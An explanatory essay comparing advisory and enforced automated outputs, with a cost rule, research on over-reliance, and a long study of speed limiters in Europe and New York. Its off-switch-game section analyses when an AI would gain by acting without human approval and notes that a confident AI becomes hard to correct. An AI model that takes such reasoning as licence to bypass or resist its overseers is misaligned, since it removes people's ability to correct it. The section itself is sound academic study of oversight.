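# Advisory and enforced AI outputs: how each fails, and when enforcement is worth the risk

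## Advice, enforcement and a rule for choosing between them

An automated system's output can be advisory or enforced. An advisory output is a recommendation or warning that has no effect unless a person acts on it. An enforced output takes effect without anyone's agreement, even if someone can override it afterwards. Designers choose between the two in speed limiters, automatic brakes, aircraft controls, drug-ordering software, AI diagnosis, risk scores, content moderation and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Several of these systems use fixed rules instead of AI, but the choice is the same. A common view is that advice fails safely, because a person can ignore a wrong recommendation, and that enforcement does not.

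Suppose a car is doing 70 miles per hour, the legal limit, when its camera misreads a sign as 20. Such errors can be common; Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes a car that showed the wrong limit at roughly one change in four. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets the manufacturer choose whether the car warns the driver or controls the speed. In a car with a warning function, a light flashes, and after about three seconds a chime sounds for at most five. In a car with a speed control function, engine power starts to drop within a second and a half. That car may also brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, which would take it from 70 to 20 in about seven and a half seconds unless the driver presses the accelerator harder.

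A wrong chime only annoys a driver who glances at the road, sees a dual carriageway and carries on. But a driver who believes it and brakes will end up doing 20 among traffic doing 70, just as if the system had cut the engine. The next day the same car may pass a school where the limit really is 20. The camera reads the sign correctly, but the driver ignores the chime because yesterday's was wrong. An engine cut would have slowed the car there. Whether advice is safer than enforcement therefore depends on how often drivers reject wrong warnings and how often they reject right ones.

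### The steps between advice and enforcement

Between a number on a dashboard and a car that slows itself lie several intermediate designs.

| Step | What the system does | What a person must do to go their own way |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays a fact, such as the speed limit or a drug's usual dose | Nothing |
| Warn | Draws attention to a problem with a light, a chime or a message | Put up with it |
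| Soft stop | Blocks the action until the user gives a reason or presses a button | Pass the block alone |
| Hard stop | Blocks the action outright | Get another person's permission, or give up |
| Act alone | Carries out the action itself | Notice in time and undo it, if the design allows |

Advice only warns the user. A soft stop goes further because it takes effect without the user's agreement, although one that a doctor can click through in a second is very close to a warning.

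Hospitals use the software terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes soft stops that usually require only an acknowledgement, and hard stops that a clinician can pass by calling a pharmacist or specialist. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* reserves "soft stop" for alerts that require a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on as a hard stop. When one hospital reports success with "hard stops", it may therefore be using what another would call soft stops. The North Carolina study also lists a design that is neither a soft stop nor a hard stop, an order form pre-filled with three, five or seven days of opioids. The form doesn't block any order, but the pre-filled number applies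 unless the prescriber changes it.

Authority can also be partial. An authority limit caps what a system can do, for instance by letting a speed limiter coast but never brake. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats authority as a weight, α, between 0 and 1. The organisation carries out α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times that of an independently validated reference process. This can work for quantities, but it makes little sense for a yes-or-no decision such as an arrest. Even with quantities, the average of a good number and a bad one may still be bad. With α at one half, averaging the limits from the misread sign and a correct map would produce a limit of 45.

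### What "fail safe" means

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it ends up in a state that does little or no harm when something goes wrong. The railway air brake is the classic case. Compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a coupling parts, the pressure falls, and each car applies its brakes with air from its own tank, which stops the train.

The design works because a stopped train is usually safe. A train stopped in a burning tunnel is not, and an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so airliners carry more than one engine instead of an engine that fails safe. The design also protects only against failures the designer anticipated. Early air brakes needed a valve at each end of every carriage, and if a railway worker forgot to open one after coupling the hoses, the carriages behind it had no working brakes.

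Under this definition, an enforced output can fail safe and an advisory one can fail dangerously, because the test is the state the failure leaves behind, not whether a person approved the output. Ignored advice leaves the situation as it would have been without the system, which is fine on the 70 road and dangerous outside the school. A limiter that can only coast slows the car gently when it fails, and the driver has time to press the pedal.

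### The rule

Five quantities are enough for a first comparison:

- p is the probability that the output is right.
- m is the rate at which people override right outputs (mistaken overrides).
- B is the benefit lost with each mistaken override.
- c is the rate at which people override wrong outputs (correct overrides).
- H is the harm that each correct override avoids.

Under advice, two things go wrong. People throw away a right output with probability pm, at a cost of B, and they go along with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), at a cost of H. The expected loss per output is

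pmB + (1 − p)(1 − c)H.

Under strict enforcement nobody overrides anything. Right outputs cost nothing and every wrong one does its harm, so the expected loss is

(1 − p)H.

Subtracting one from the other, enforcement is better when

pmB > (1 − p)cH.

The left side is what mistaken overrides cost. The right side is what correct overrides save.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, people catch 80% of its errors, and a wrong output does ten times as much harm as a right one does good (p = 0.95, c = 0.8, B = 1, H = 10). Out of 1,000 outputs, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If the outputs are advisory, people catch 40 of the 50 errors and avoid 400 units of harm. If they also override half of the right outputs (m = 0.5), they lose 475 units of benefit, so enforcement is better. If they override only a fifth of the right outputs (m = 0.2), they lose 190 units, so advice is better. The two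 options break even at an m of about 0.42.

The system was 95% accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone cannot determine whether to enforce its outputs. A more accurate system should sometimes have less authority. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time, but each error does 100 times as much harm as a success does good. At m = 0.5 and c = 0.8, it should stay advisory, because enforcement would gain 0.495 and lose 0.80. With the same m, it is better to enforce a system that is right only 80% of the time if its errors do no more harm than its successes do good and people catch 30% of the errors (a gain of 0.40 against a loss of 0.06).

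Dividing the rule through gives a form that is easier to reason with:

p / (1 − p) > (c / m) × (H / B).

The ratio c/m measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones. In the worked example, the odds of a right output are 19 to 1 and a wrong output does 10 times as much harm as a right one does good, so advice is worth keeping only if people override wrong outputs at least 1.9 times as often as right ones. If they override both equally often, c/m is 1, and enforcement beats advice when pB > (1 − p)H, meaning the output does more good than harm on average. Otherwise, advice is worse than no output, because people follow wrong outputs as readily as right ones. By this arithmetic, an alert that people treat the same way whether it is right or wrong should be either enforced or removed, unless someone can redesign it so that people can tell the difference.

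As c approaches zero, the right side of the rule vanishes, so any mistaken overriding favours enforcement. This is a stronger argument against the safety of advice than for enforcement, because wrong outputs then do the same harm under both designs, (1 − p)H, and the person who formally has the last word prevents none of it. If m is also close to zero, the two designs have nearly the same effects, regardless of who legally made the decision.

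Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar rule earlier, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. Their expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms (warnings when nothing is wrong), the benefit or harm of each outcome, and the prior probability of failure. Their test compares the machine with a person working alone, whereas the rule above compares it with a person who has already seen the machine's output and may judge differently as a result.

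Few real systems are purely advisory or fully enforced. The European speed control function acts without the driver's agreement, but the driver can override it, so it has its own m and c, both presumably lower than those of a chime. The same algebra applies to intermediate steps, so moving from a warning to a soft stop is worthwhile if p × (the fall in m) × B exceeds (1 − p) × (the fall in c) × H.

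### How people treat right and wrong outputs

Researchers have studied m and c for decades under other names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice (measured by m) and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice (measured by 1 − c).

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission (following incorrect advice) from errors of omission (missing a problem the aid did not flag). Errors of commission lower c. The rule does not cover errors of omission, because there is no output to override. For example, a driver who has come to rely on the chime speeds past a sign the camera did not detect.

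Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings unread because most of them have been irrelevant. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. However, m and c cannot be calculated from an override rate alone. Suppose nine alerts in ten are wrong. Clinicians who dismiss all the wrong alerts and no others will override 90% of alerts and have an m of zero. Clinicians who dismiss 90% of alerts at random will have the same override rate but an m of 0.9.

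For AI advice, c often looks low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without AI help on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. One form of help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly. The gain on the 76 it had answered wrongly was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the model's output directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not, which puts c below 0.5. In the worked example, a c of 0.5 would lower the break-even m from 0.42 to 0.26. These questions were hard for the model, though, and c may differ on easier ones, where errors are rarer and perhaps more obvious.

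The way a system presents its output also affects c. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people tended to over-rely on an assistant when its verdict came with its evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence score. Showing two contrasting outputs as a debate seemed to reduce the problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. That lowers both m and c and may not improve their ratio. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it helps to ask people to decide before they see the recommendation, and to give explanations that make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch.

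Part of the pressure to comply comes from how people expect others to judge them, or how they judge themselves. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss when a mistake went against the machine's recommendation. A doctor in that position may follow advice she doubts, even though she is formally free to reject it, because a mistake would be worse for her if she had overruled the machine.

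*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that bypassing people would never be worthwhile if they combined advice with their own knowledge perfectly. It also proves that when people treat the AI's information as independent of their own but the two overlap, the AI alone does better than the person with AI help once its capability passes a certain level. When the overlap is severe, that level is the person's own ability. Both results are theorems about a model, but they imply that anyone who expects advice to remain the better design as machines improve must also expect people to get better at using it.

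In practice, m and c are hard to measure. An override often leaves no evidence of whether it was correct, because nobody sees what the rejected recommendation would have led to. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) faces this problem in working out when a person should simply follow an algorithm, since the data leave some of the necessary quantities undetermined. It therefore keeps the human decision as the baseline and hands a case to the AI only if that lowers the loss even under the worst values the data allow.

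A system can enforce some outputs and leave others advisory. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a policy chose between the AI's answer and the person's based on the gap in predicted probability between the AI's first and second choices. The policy scored higher than every other arrangement, though on reused responses rather than with a new group of people. It can also fail when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

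### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot built to maximise a person's utility gains by letting that person stop it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

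*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant program is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the program asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, for an average gain of 30, and otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when it is good for her, asking first is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad for her. This holds even when the machine is confident. If the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40.

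The argument depends entirely on that assumption about the human. In the terms of the rule, the assumption is that m = 0 and c = 1, so mistaken overrides cause no loss and advice can never do worse than enforcement. The common view of advice is correct under exactly these conditions, and the margin for error can be small. Neth points out that the program might mishear Alice. With the second set of numbers, booking outright becomes the better choice once the chance of mistaking a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, is a little over 1%.

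Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are open about this. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

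Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if reversals were random, and the first is what it gains because they are not. A robot with little doubt about the right action therefore has little reason to wait for an erratic human, which makes it hard to correct if its confidence is misplaced. Making it doubtful about everything would not solve this, since it would then be of little use.

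Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and reduced the game to the five numbers in the rule: the chance that the action is good (p), the chances that the human correctly judges a good action (1 − m) and a bad action (c), and the average gain (B) and loss (H). Acting at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H. Waiting is worth p(1 − m)B − (1 − p)(1 − c)H. Acting at once is therefore worth more than waiting exactly when pmB > (1 − p)cH.

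Even a perfectly rational human may not be worth waiting for if she lacks information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one, which crashes. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best response is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average gain of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant enforces its choice only with old code, where a mistake loses 1 rather than 5, and lets the user decide on new code.

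Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. When each party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make it optimal for the machine to defer less.

### What the rule leaves out

The off-switch game models a single decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) notes this limit and builds a model in which the human privately knows her preferences and the AI privately knows how good its proposals are. The rule has the same limit because it averages over separate outputs with fixed losses, an assumption that real deployments break in several ways.

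Thousands of users can meet the same error at once. Thatcham Research, the British vehicle-testing organisation behind the results in Autocar, says the three speed-assistance systems it tested represent 10% of those in new cars. Under advice, each driver judges a misread sign separately and some catch it, whereas under enforcement the error takes effect wherever the software is used. The harm per error may then rise with the number of errors. A benefits office can sort out one wrongly cancelled payment in an afternoon, but ten thousand in a week would overwhelm it.

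An appeal can shrink H if it comes quickly and the person affected knows how to make one. It also moves the work of catching errors from the operator to the people those errors hurt. An appeal achieves nothing when the harm is irreversible. A rule that treats one death as some number of minor inconveniences may also recommend a trade that nobody would defend. Delay is a drawback even when the objection is correct. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert, close to a hard stop, that caused clinically important delays in patients' treatment. Advice also takes time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports that one large academic health system produced 53,106 interruptive alerts a month for its inpatients, which took about 71 hours of staff effort.

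The hardest omission to repair is that m and c change over time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it. False alarms teach people to dismiss warnings, so m rises. A long run of good outputs teaches them to stop checking, so c falls just as errors become rare enough to surprise them. Under enforcement, people get no practice at making the decision, yet they may be expected to take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. A choice based on m and c measured in the first month of a trial may therefore be wrong by the second year. With speed assistance, Thatcham worries that drivers who keep seeing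 wrong limits will switch the system off, which European rules let them do until they next start the car.

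## Speed limiters that warn, resist or block

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) determines the speed limit on a road and responds if the vehicle exceeds it. Some cars read roadside signs with a camera, others use satellite positioning to look up the limit on a digital map, and many do both. A camera can pick up a sign meant for a parallel road, or an unofficial one, as the British consumer organisation Which? points out in *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*. Signs can also be missing or vandalised, and some limits, such as a national default for a type of road, are not posted as a number. A map works without signs, but it can be out of date, and it gives the wrong limit if the receiver places the car on the wrong road.

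Under the European Commission's rules, the speed limit on a physical road sign takes precedence over anything stored in the car. The rules describe a camera combined with satellite positioning and current maps as the most reliable arrangement, but don't require it. Cars also don't have to work out limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether they are towing a trailer. They can assume the most common case instead, so a car may miss a school limit that applies only at certain hours and still comply.

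Once the car has a speed limit to apply, its mildest response to speeding is a light and a chime. A stronger warning comes through the accelerator pedal, which can vibrate or push back against the driver's foot. The driver can still press through the resistance, so it is advice that takes some effort to ignore. With a limiter, pressing the pedal further has no effect once the car reaches the limit. But most limiters let the driver override them with a harder press or a button, which makes them soft stops. A limiter with no override would be a hard stop.

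### The Leeds estimates

The most detailed estimates of what each version could achieve come from *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, University of Leeds, 2008). It predicted that if every suitable vehicle in Britain had ISA, injury crashes would fall by 2.7% with advice, 12.0% with a limiter that drivers can override and 28.9% with one that they cannot. On these figures, drivers lose 58% of the possible reduction by overriding a limiter and 91% by ignoring a warning.

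Nobody drove with an unbreakable limiter to produce the 28.9%. The researchers fitted an overridable, map-based limiter to 20 Skoda estates, and 79 people used the cars for their everyday driving. Each person drove for a month without the limiter, four months with it and a final month without it. The researchers then built four sets of speeds:

- For driving without ISA, they used the first month.
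- For an overridable limiter, they used all the driving in the next four months.
- For a limiter with no override, they used only the parts of those four months when the driver had left the limiter on.
- For advice, they adjusted the overridable limiter's results by a ratio from LAVIA, a French trial that had tested both versions.

They fed each set into published statistical models that relate speed to crash risk and applied the results to the crashes on each type of road. The effect of the override varied widely from road to road.

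| Road | Advice | Limiter with override | Limiter without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph A-road | 2% | 10% | 54% |
| 40 mph unclassified road | 3% | 47% | 61% |
| 60 mph unclassified road | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 70 mph motorway | 8% | 14% | 25% |

*Predicted reduction in crash risk for an equipped car, from Carsten and colleagues.*

The 28.9% figure is probably too high. Drivers overrode the limiter most on urban A-roads and motorways, presumably often because the road ahead was clear. Dropping the stretches where they overrode it leaves a larger share of slow traffic in the data. A limiter they couldn't override would have held cars at the limit on the clear stretches, which is still faster than slow traffic. However, the trial's limiter let cars go slightly over the limit, which lowers the figure.

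The gap between advice and the overridable limiter is also uncertain. On 30 and 40 mph roads, the researchers used one speed-crash model for advice and another for both limiters, so part of the gap may come from the change of model. Some detailed results also look odd. For example, on 50 mph motorways, advice appears to prevent 16% of crashes and the overridable limiter only 5%.

The calculation also has no term for limiter errors, which matters more for the choice between advice and enforcement. If a limiter held a car at 20 among traffic doing 70, the models would generally count the lower speed as safer. In the terms of the rule, the Leeds figures estimate the benefit of right outputs and how much of that benefit is lost when drivers override the limiter. They don't include the harm of wrong outputs, which is the main reason to have an override.

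An earlier estimate from the same university was lower. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that a limiter with no override would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. If it also responded to current traffic and weather, the figures rose to 36% and 59%. The 2008 study covered only fixed limits, so its 28.9% should be compared with the 20%. Both are estimates rather than counts of crashes prevented. By 2008, the Leeds researchers also had the trial data and newer research on speed and crashes, as Tate and Carsten (2008) explain in *Implementation Scenarios*.

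The effect on fatal crashes is larger because they increase more steeply with speed. Carsten's slides *ISA* summarise research in which injury crashes rise roughly with the square of speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power. If traffic slows by 5%, injury crashes should fall by about 10% and fatal crashes by about 19%.

### New York City's fleet

New York City has tested a limiter on its own vehicles, in a trial that included a control group and real map errors. In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) compared 270 equipped vehicles with 270 similar vehicles without a limiter. They matched most pairs by make, model and year, and looked at the 60 days before and after each device was switched on. Because heavy traffic makes speeding impossible for much of the day, they excluded time when a vehicle's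 speed was more than 5 mph below the limit.

Before activation, the equipped vehicles spent 3.17% of that time more than 11 mph over the limit. Afterwards the share was 1.14%, a fall of 64%. In the control vehicles it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. The device acted only above the 11 mph margin, and speeding within the margin did not change, which is good evidence that the limiter caused the fall. Severe speeding fell least on 25 mph roads, by half, and most on 50 mph roads, by 82%.

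The city also fitted limiters to vehicles with a record of camera tickets or speeding alerts. In 130 of these, severe speeding fell by 49%, while speeding within the margin rose slightly. Yahoodik and colleagues call this result preliminary because it covers only 30 days before and after activation and had no matched control group. They also report that 59 of the 61 worst vehicles in this group improved, compared with 41 of the other 61. Some of that difference would have appeared without a limiter. They ranked the vehicles on driving before activation, and a vehicle that ranks badly because of one unusually bad month will tend to do better in the next.

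Some vehicles still went more than 11 mph over the speed limit because the device cannot brake. A vehicle can gather speed downhill, or enter a zone with a lower limit at a speed that was within the previous one. The driver can also press the override button.

The device's map was sometimes wrong. New York has stacked roads, where one runs above another, and fast arterials with slower service roads beside them. A satellite position may not show which of the two a vehicle is on, so the device sometimes applied the wrong limit. Several features kept the harm small:

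- **A tolerance.** The limiter allowed 11 mph over the limit on its map. If the map said 25 on a 30 mph road, the limiter engaged at 36, so a driver keeping to the real limit would not notice. If the map said 25 on a 50 mph road, the vehicle would be held to 36 instead of 25.
- **No braking.** The device stopped the vehicle from accelerating and let it coast down, which gave the driver and the traffic behind time to react.
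- **An override button.** Pressing it lifted the limit for 15 seconds, for example to merge onto a highway. At 50 mph that covers about 335 metres, so a driver on a long stretch of wrongly mapped road would have to keep pressing.
- **Map corrections.** Fleet staff drew boundaries around problem areas by hand and set the right limits there. These areas overlapped with places where the city's vehicle-tracking system had already shown wrong limits, so other fleets could look for them in advance.

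If the device lost its satellite signal and could not determine the speed limit, it switched to a preset top speed or stopped limiting speed. Without a limit, the vehicle behaves as if it had no limiter, which is normally safe when there is a driver.

The tolerance let drivers do 31 in a 20 mph zone, 55% over the limit, but only 61 in a 50 mph zone, 22% over. Speeding in the 20 mph zone is far more dangerous to pedestrians. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest a margin of 20% instead, which would allow 24 in a 20 mph zone and 60 in a 50 mph zone. That would protect pedestrians better but worsen the effects of map errors. On a 50 mph road that the map listed as 25, a vehicle would slow to 30 instead of 36.

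The study shows that a limiter with an override can cut severe speeding by well over half when drivers cannot switch it off and their employer can track them. It measured speeding, not crashes. It also gives no count of button presses, so we cannot tell how often drivers overrode right limits (m) or wrong ones (c).

### How often the car has the wrong limit

European approval tests measure accuracy by distance. A car passes if it identifies the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests, published by Thatcham Research in June 2026, that also scored three cars at each point where the limit changed. The worst, which Autocar identifies as an MG ZS, was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes.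 The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.39% and 90.3%.

The two measures differ because a car can drive a long way between changes. Suppose a 100-mile route has 40 speed limit changes. A car gets ten of them wrong, and each time it shows the wrong limit for 0.8 miles before another sign corrects it. It is wrong for 8 miles, so it scores 92% by distance and 75% by changes. A long motorway drive under a single limit raises the distance score but barely affects the score by changes.

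For a limiter, accuracy where the speed limit changes usually matters more. There, the car has to give the driver new information or slow down, and the driver may not yet know the limit. If each change counts as one output, the MG's p is 0.743 instead of 0.913. The odds that an output is right are then about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, which makes enforcement much harder to justify. For the BMW, the odds are about 9 to 1 instead of 61 to 1.

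These odds overstate the danger, because a limiter does little harm when it reads a limit that is too high. It fails to hold the car back, but the driver is no worse off than in a car without a limiter, unless they trust the limit shown on the dashboard. The greater danger is a reading that is too low, which can slow the car in fast traffic. Thatcham's published scores do not separate the two kinds of error.

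Cruise control removes much of this difference. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Some versions change that speed when the car reads a new limit, so a reading that is too high can make the car accelerate. All three cars in Thatcham's tests displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that cruise control can brake or accelerate harshly in response to such readings. Harsh braking endangers the car behind, as false emergency braking does.

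A car's speed limiter can be advisory in ordinary driving and enforced under cruise control. If a car otherwise only warns the driver, the European Commission's rules let the manufacturer choose whether it slows down automatically under cruise control or flashes and chimes. In the United States, according to Yahoodik and colleagues, some Ford models adjust the cruising speed automatically, while General Motors lets the driver accept or reject the new speed.

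Thatcham recommends filtering out speed limits that a country does not use. This simple filter would reject a reading of 5 or 100, but not a misread 20 on a 70 mph road, because 20 is a real limit on other roads. Comparing the camera's reading with a map could catch that error, but a real temporary limit of 20 at roadworks would conflict with the map in the same way. The European preference for real signs exists partly for such cases.

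### Why drivers switch it off

If a wrong reading leads the driver to turn the system off, it does more harm than one unnecessary chime. Switching off overrides every output, right or wrong, until the next start, so m and c both become 1 and the system has no effect. A driver who rejected only the wrong warnings would keep all the benefit of the right ones, but that takes attention at every change of limit, whereas switching off takes a few seconds at the start of a trip.

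Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025 and found that 46% of those with speed assistance turned it off at least some of the time. Most of them said they felt they didn't need it, so the survey only partly supports Thatcham's worry about errors. Even a perfectly accurate system would annoy a driver who wants to do 35mph in a 30mph zone, and some drivers may say "I don't need it" when they mean that they want to speed.

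More forceful designs are not always more annoying. In *ISA Interface Study*, Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) had 30 people drive a simulator with five versions of ISA, which they could override but not switch off. The study recommended a limiter on its own, followed by a resisting pedal and a limiter with a vibrating pedal. It advised against an audible warning or a vibrating pedal without a limiter. A limiter can act quietly, whereas the audible warning in this study beeped every five seconds until the driver slowed down.

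The same experiment gives little evidence that limiters reduce speed more. On 30 mph roads, the audible warning and the vibrating pedal both lowered average speed by a statistically significant amount. The limiter on its own did not produce a significant reduction at any speed limit. Average speed is a poor test of a limiter, though, because a limiter mainly removes the highest speeds. British drivers also tend to keep to limits already, as the study notes, and 30 people are too few to detect small effects.

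Drivers accept enforcement more readily when it allows some speeding before it acts. Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *ISA in the USA*, described one system to each of 1,802 American drivers, either a warning, a resisting pedal or a limiter. More than 60% found the warning acceptable, compared with about half for the pedal or the limiter. Only a quarter to a third of each group would accept a system that activated at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, but most would accept one that activated at 10 mph over. These drivers judged only a description, and using a system may make people like it more or less.

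The Leeds estimates assume that the benefits of ISA rise in proportion to the number of vehicles that have it. If the benefits also rise in proportion to the time it is on, an overridable limiter that drivers left on only a quarter of the time would prevent 3% of injury crashes, slightly more than the 2.7% prevented by advice that nobody switched off. The real comparison is less favourable to the limiter, because the drivers who switch it off are probably the ones who speed most.

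ISA does not seem to train people to drive more slowly without it. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, finds little sign of a lasting effect in past trials. It also describes a trial in which 284 drivers used a resisting pedal for 5 to 11 months. Their speeds crept up after the initial drop but stayed below those of other drivers while the pedal was active.

### What the law requires

New York State passed a law aimed at repeat speeders in May 2026. News reports gave the impression that the speed-limiting device it requires has no override. ABC7 New York's *'Super speeder' drivers in New York will have to install speed-limiting devices* said the device "actually prevents a vehicle from speeding". Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's Stop Super Speeders Proposal* (2026) described devices that prevent cars from exceeding the limit, and the bill's sponsor used similar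 words.

*Installation and operation of intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026), a statute published by the New York State Senate, requires the device to let the driver override it manually and exceed the speed limit when traffic makes that necessary. Tampering with the device carries a fine of $1,500 to $2,500 and a twelve-month suspension of the vehicle's registration, but using the override does not count as tampering.

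The statute authorises New York City to adopt a local law ordering drivers to install a device, but does not itself order any driver to do so. The city does not appear to have adopted such a law yet. The state provision takes effect on 26 May 2027 and expires on 1 July 2032. Under the local law, an owner with 16 school-zone speed-camera violations on one vehicle within twelve months would generally have to fit a device to every vehicle they own. The first order would last a year, and later orders would last longer.

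| | New cars in the EU | New York City's fleet | Repeat speeders in New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Every buyer | Drivers of chosen city vehicles | Owners with 16 camera violations on one vehicle in a year |
| What it does | Warns or limits, as the manufacturer chooses | Limits, mostly at 10 or 11 mph over | Limits, to standards the city must set |
| Override | Press the accelerator harder | Button, for 15 seconds | Manual, with details left to the city |
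| Can the driver switch it off? | Yes, until the next start | No | No |

Both laws preserve the driver's ability to override the limiter. The European Commission's rules forbid a limiter that the driver can override only by pressing the pedal to the floor, unless the driver has chosen that setting. They are based on the principle that the driver is always responsible for obeying the limit and that ISA is a best-effort aid. The main difference is that a European driver can switch the system off for a whole trip, while a New York owner under an order would have to override it each time. The European rules also let a manufacturer fit only a warning, the version with the smallest predicted benefit in the Leeds study.

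New York's law is stricter but easier to justify under the rule. Sixteen violations are good evidence that a vehicle's drivers ignore correct limits, so their m is high. An owner can also contest the order before having to install the device, which is better than appealing after the harm, although the hearing cannot reopen the earlier tickets.

How well the law works will depend largely on the details of the override. If one press lifted the limit for a whole trip, the device would be little stronger than a chime. The city's fleet managers can remotely tighten a vehicle's settings if its driver abuses the button. But under the state law, the city may use a device's data only to check that the owner has installed and maintained it, so it seems the city could not punish an owner for pressing the button too often, and it may struggle to find out how often people do.

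Europe collects more information about overrides. Manufacturers must report how much driving is done with ISA on and off, and how much with drivers observing or overriding the limit the car has read. But they do not have to report whether that limit was right, so the reports cannot be used to tell mistaken overrides from correct ones.

### Should the override go?

The best argument for removing the override is that, in the Leeds estimates, limiters reduce injury crashes by 28.9% without it and only 12.0% with it. Out of every 100 injury crashes today, a limiter with an override would leave 88 and one without would leave 71. Removing the override would do more harm than good only if wrong limits caused at least 17 extra crashes for each of those 100. That seems a lot, given that most unnecessary slowdowns end without a crash. If the 2005 estimate of 20% replaces the 28.9%, the margin shrinks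 to 8, which is still large. Some drivers would also welcome a limiter with no override. In the survey Carsten and colleagues ran for their 2008 study, about a third of 1,459 British drivers said they would buy one, though these are probably not the people who speed most.

The case against removing the override starts with Thatcham's results. Suppose drivers override wrong limits five times as often as right ones. With the MG's accuracy where speed limits change, removing the override is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong limit is less than 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. With the BMW's accuracy, the harm can be up to 1.9 times the benefit. A wrong limit in a car with no override could hold a driver at 20 on a fast road, and a software or map error could do this to thousands of drivers on the same day. None of these studies measured how many crashes that would cause, so H is unknown,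 and the estimate of 17 crashes is a threshold, not evidence of safety.

Emergencies are a weaker objection to intelligent speed assistance (ISA) while drivers can override it with a button. Yahoodik and colleagues list as a misconception the belief that ISA would stop someone from driving fast in an emergency. Without the button, that belief would be true, although how often speeding helps in an emergency is a separate question.

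New York's fleet shows that much of the benefit is possible without removing the override. A button that lifts the limit for 15 seconds gives drivers enough time to merge, but it is tiresome to keep pressing for a whole trip. The short override should therefore lower m more than it lowers c, except where a wrong limit covers a long stretch of road.

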